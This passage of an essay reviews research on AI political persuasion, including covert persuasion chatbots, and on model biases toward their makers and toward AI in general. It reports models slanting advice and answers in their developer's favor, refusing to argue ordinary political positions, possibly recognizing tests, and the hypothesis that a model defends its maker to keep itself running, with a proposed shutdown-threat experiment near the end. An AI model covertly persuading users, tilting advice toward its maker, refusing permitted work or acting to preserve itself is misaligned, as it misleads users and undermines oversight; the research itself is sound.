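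In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le also found that AI models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). AI super PACs might therefore persuade voters more effectively with chatbots than with attack ads, if they could get voters to talk to the chatbots.

### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

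*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to the way people normally use AI. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot argued covertly against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

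Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 21.

Both studies find that a model that argues openly and has someone's attention can change many minds, at least for a while. The studies probably differ in how much argument people heard. Hackenburg's participants spent 14 minutes discussing one proposal with a partner that kept to the subject. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may hardly mention economic policy in two months, and when she does, a chatbot that is covertly persuading her has to fit its case into an answer to whatever she asked.

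*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that models instructed to argue a side persuaded people, but ordinary informational conversations didn't shift people's views toward the model's own political position.

In Annenberg's survey, 68 percent of American adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If both of Velez and colleagues' results held for AI policy, one open conversation with each of these adults would lower that share by about 14 percentage points, to 54 percent, which is still a majority. Covert arguing would lower it by less than one point. The open campaign would also require about 177 million people to agree to a debate, and Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force anyone to debate.

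A one-point shift could still decide a close vote, and eight weeks is short compared with years of daily use. People may also discuss AI with a chatbot more often than they discuss an economic policy with one. No one knows whether the effect would add up across conversations or fade between them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI persuasion was working outside experiments and found none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence. Both are probably right about the present, though successful persuasion in private conversations would be hard for anyone but the company running the AI to see.

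### Getting people to act

A coalition that can get its supporters to act doesn't have to convert its opponents. In Olson's theory, getting supporters to act is the hard part. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behavior as well as attitudes.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations of real money. After talking to Claude or to a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a nonpolitical chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had collected money for the same charity for seven years. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

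A chatbot that only gave advice had much less effect. In Cheung's *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026), people chose how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or no one. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and more convincing than the human, but donations didn't differ between the groups.

The arguments that change opinions may also be less effective at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at prompting political action. In the charity experiment, Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve. An assistant might help the coalition more by telling a willing user what her call to Congress would achieve than by giving a skeptic a lot of information.

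AI can also change what people tell their representatives by drafting their messages. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers had AI models improve people's posts on contested subjects such as feminism and abortion. Google's Gemma model shifted the posts toward support on every topic except atheism. Models shifted posts even when instructed to preserve the meaning. If the same happened to letters about an AI bill, legislators would read opinions slightly different from their constituents' own. But the posts weren't about AI policy, so the direction of any shift in such letters is a guess.

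### Conversations about AI itself

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closest to testing what people conclude about AI after discussing it with AI. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, which were not instructed to persuade them. Some discussed travel, and the rest discussed policy proposals. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned chatbots, such as whether a chatbot should be inoffensive by default and whether it may use past conversations without informing the user.

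About 44 percent of those who discussed the chatbot proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that is noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The average shifts were similar to those in earlier events where citizens had read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the same proposals with one another. The six models had about the same effect.

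This is consistent with the finding that ordinary conversations leave people no closer to a model's own politics, since people can change their minds without all moving toward the model's views. It is also mildly reassuring, because a model that promoted its maker's interests would have been less likely to produce the same shifts as a citizens' discussion. But the proposals mostly concerned how chatbots should behave, and none covered whether a government should be able to suspend one.

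No published experiment seems to have tested the coalition scenario directly. Such an experiment could give several thousand people an AI assistant for six months. One group would get an unmodified version, another a version that favored lighter AI regulation whenever the subject arose, and a third a version that favored stricter regulation. Before and after the six months, researchers would ask participants about specific rules, including a power to switch AI systems off. They would also give everyone a chance to write to a legislator.

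### Do assistants favor their makers?

An assistant could help the coalition without any persuasion campaign if its ordinary answers leaned in its maker's favor. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 damaging news stories about those companies. Other models graded how favorable each answer was. On the study's scale, 0 means a model treats its maker like any other company, and 1 means it always excuses its maker and condemns the rest.

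Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The researchers found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. These biases are too small for anyone to notice in a single conversation. In one exchange, a DeepSeek model read that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting OpenAI's data, and answered that this was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more. Finke and Casper picked that answer because it was unusually favorable.

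Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found similar favoritism in practical advice. Claude models rated an AI crash as less likely when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the user was considering one in another company. In another test, a user was deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one, and asked for relevant research. When the duller job was at Anthropic, 50 percent of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful, compared with 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI in these tests, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results don't give a fair ranking of companies.

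*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tests whether models favor AI in general, rather than one company. The researchers asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75 percent of their lists of recommendations, usually in first place. That could simply be good advice, so the researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with government records. In the records, AI jobs paid about 3 percent more than closely matched jobs, but the models raised their estimates by 10 percent when the researchers changed only the job title to an AI-related one.

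Advice like this could enlarge the coalition without mentioning politics. A student who chooses an AI degree because a chatbot ranked it first will have a career at stake when a legislature debates AI rules four years later. This would be an example of version (b), where AI gains allies without intending to.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues found in *AI-AI Bias* (2024) that models choosing between descriptions of products or research papers mostly preferred AI-written text to human-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, so the models appear to favor AI-written text in general.

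This result provides little evidence about public opinion, but it could matter in markets. If AI agents did a company's purchasing, suppliers who wrote their own sales material might lose business until they used AI to write it. More firms would then depend on AI, whatever their owners thought of it.

### How assistants answer political questions

None of these biases shows that assistants argue for lighter AI regulation. The closest large audit of political answers, Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), covers 7,500 conversations with six assistants. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then asked about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or pineapple on pizza.

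On abortion, GPT's answers agreed with each user's view. Google's Gemma gave no user a position. Claude gave one to 35 percent of strongly conservative users and to almost no one else. Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six assistants gave the same position to every user.

Timoneda didn't ask about AI policy, and the results suggest two possibilities. If an assistant treated AI regulation the way GPT treats abortion, it would tell a user who wanted strict rules that strict rules are sensible. That might harden existing opinions, but it would recruit few people to the coalition. If the assistant treated AI regulation as a settled question, like climate change, it would give every user the answer its developer considered correct.

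*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a study the Center ran just before the 2026 midterms. In it, 160 people asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, first with memory of earlier conversations switched on and then with it off. Researchers could use this method to study how several companies' assistants answer the same people's questions about a bill that would restrict those companies.

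### Dependence, and thinking as a consumer

Two trials help explain the attachment that GPT-4o's users showed. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

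In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user in trials with about 3,500 people. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed growing signs of attachment to them and came to see them more as friends than as tools. Participants' emotional and social health didn't noticeably improve.

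This is better evidence for the growth link than the #keep4o posts, because it shows that a developer's design choice can cause attachment. It doesn't show that attached users would oppose regulation. To test that, researchers could give half of a large group free use of a personal agent for a year, then ask everyone whether the state should be able to suspend such agents after an accident. If the people given the agent were much less likely to say yes, dependence on it would be changing their political views.

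Culpepper and Thelen's account of platform power depends on a different change, between thinking as a consumer and thinking as a citizen. In *Cuing Consumerism* (2012), Bauer, Wilkie and colleagues found that even a single word can have some effect on how people think. They had people imagine a water shortage, and called some of them "consumers" and others "individuals". The "consumers" felt less responsible for saving water than the "individuals" did, and trusted others less to save it.

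A survey could apply the same idea to AI. Half the respondents would first list what they use an AI assistant for, and the other half would list decisions they think elected officials should make. Everyone would then say whether they supported a six-month suspension of unsafe systems. A large gap between the groups would suggest that AI companies could weaken support for a suspension by reminding people of what they would lose, and that their opponents could win some of those people back by talking about who should be in charge, as the Danish union did with Uber.

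### Who holds the persuasive power

If AI persuades for whoever uses it, the counter-coalition benefits too. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups. The choice of model would matter, since Chen and colleagues found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Opponents of a data center would also have to use an AI company's product to campaign against the AI industry.

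Developers decide what their models will argue. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), several models could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote one. That seems wise, but models can also refuse to argue for ordinary political positions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer OpenAI model refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten attempts. A company could use the same control to stop its model from helping people who want to regulate the company.

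Simple measures may offer some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also reports that people were less persuaded when they knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief general warning helped too.

In all these cases people, whether campaigners or executives, would still hold the power. Persuasion would matter to the transfer of power to AI only if AI systems used it for ends that neither their users nor their developers had chosen. Finke and Casper consider this as one possible reason why some models defend their makers, because a model might have learned that its maker's good reputation helps keep it running. But a company could also have instilled this loyalty deliberately, or by accident, for instance by training the model on employees' writing.

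Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The newest models from the four companies showed the least favoritism, which could mean that developers are reducing it or that newer models recognize when they are being tested. Researchers could learn more by telling a model that its maker plans to shut it down, then asking about the company's scandals. A model that had simply absorbed loyalty in training should keep making excuses for the company, while one that defended the company to protect itself would have much less reason to continue.
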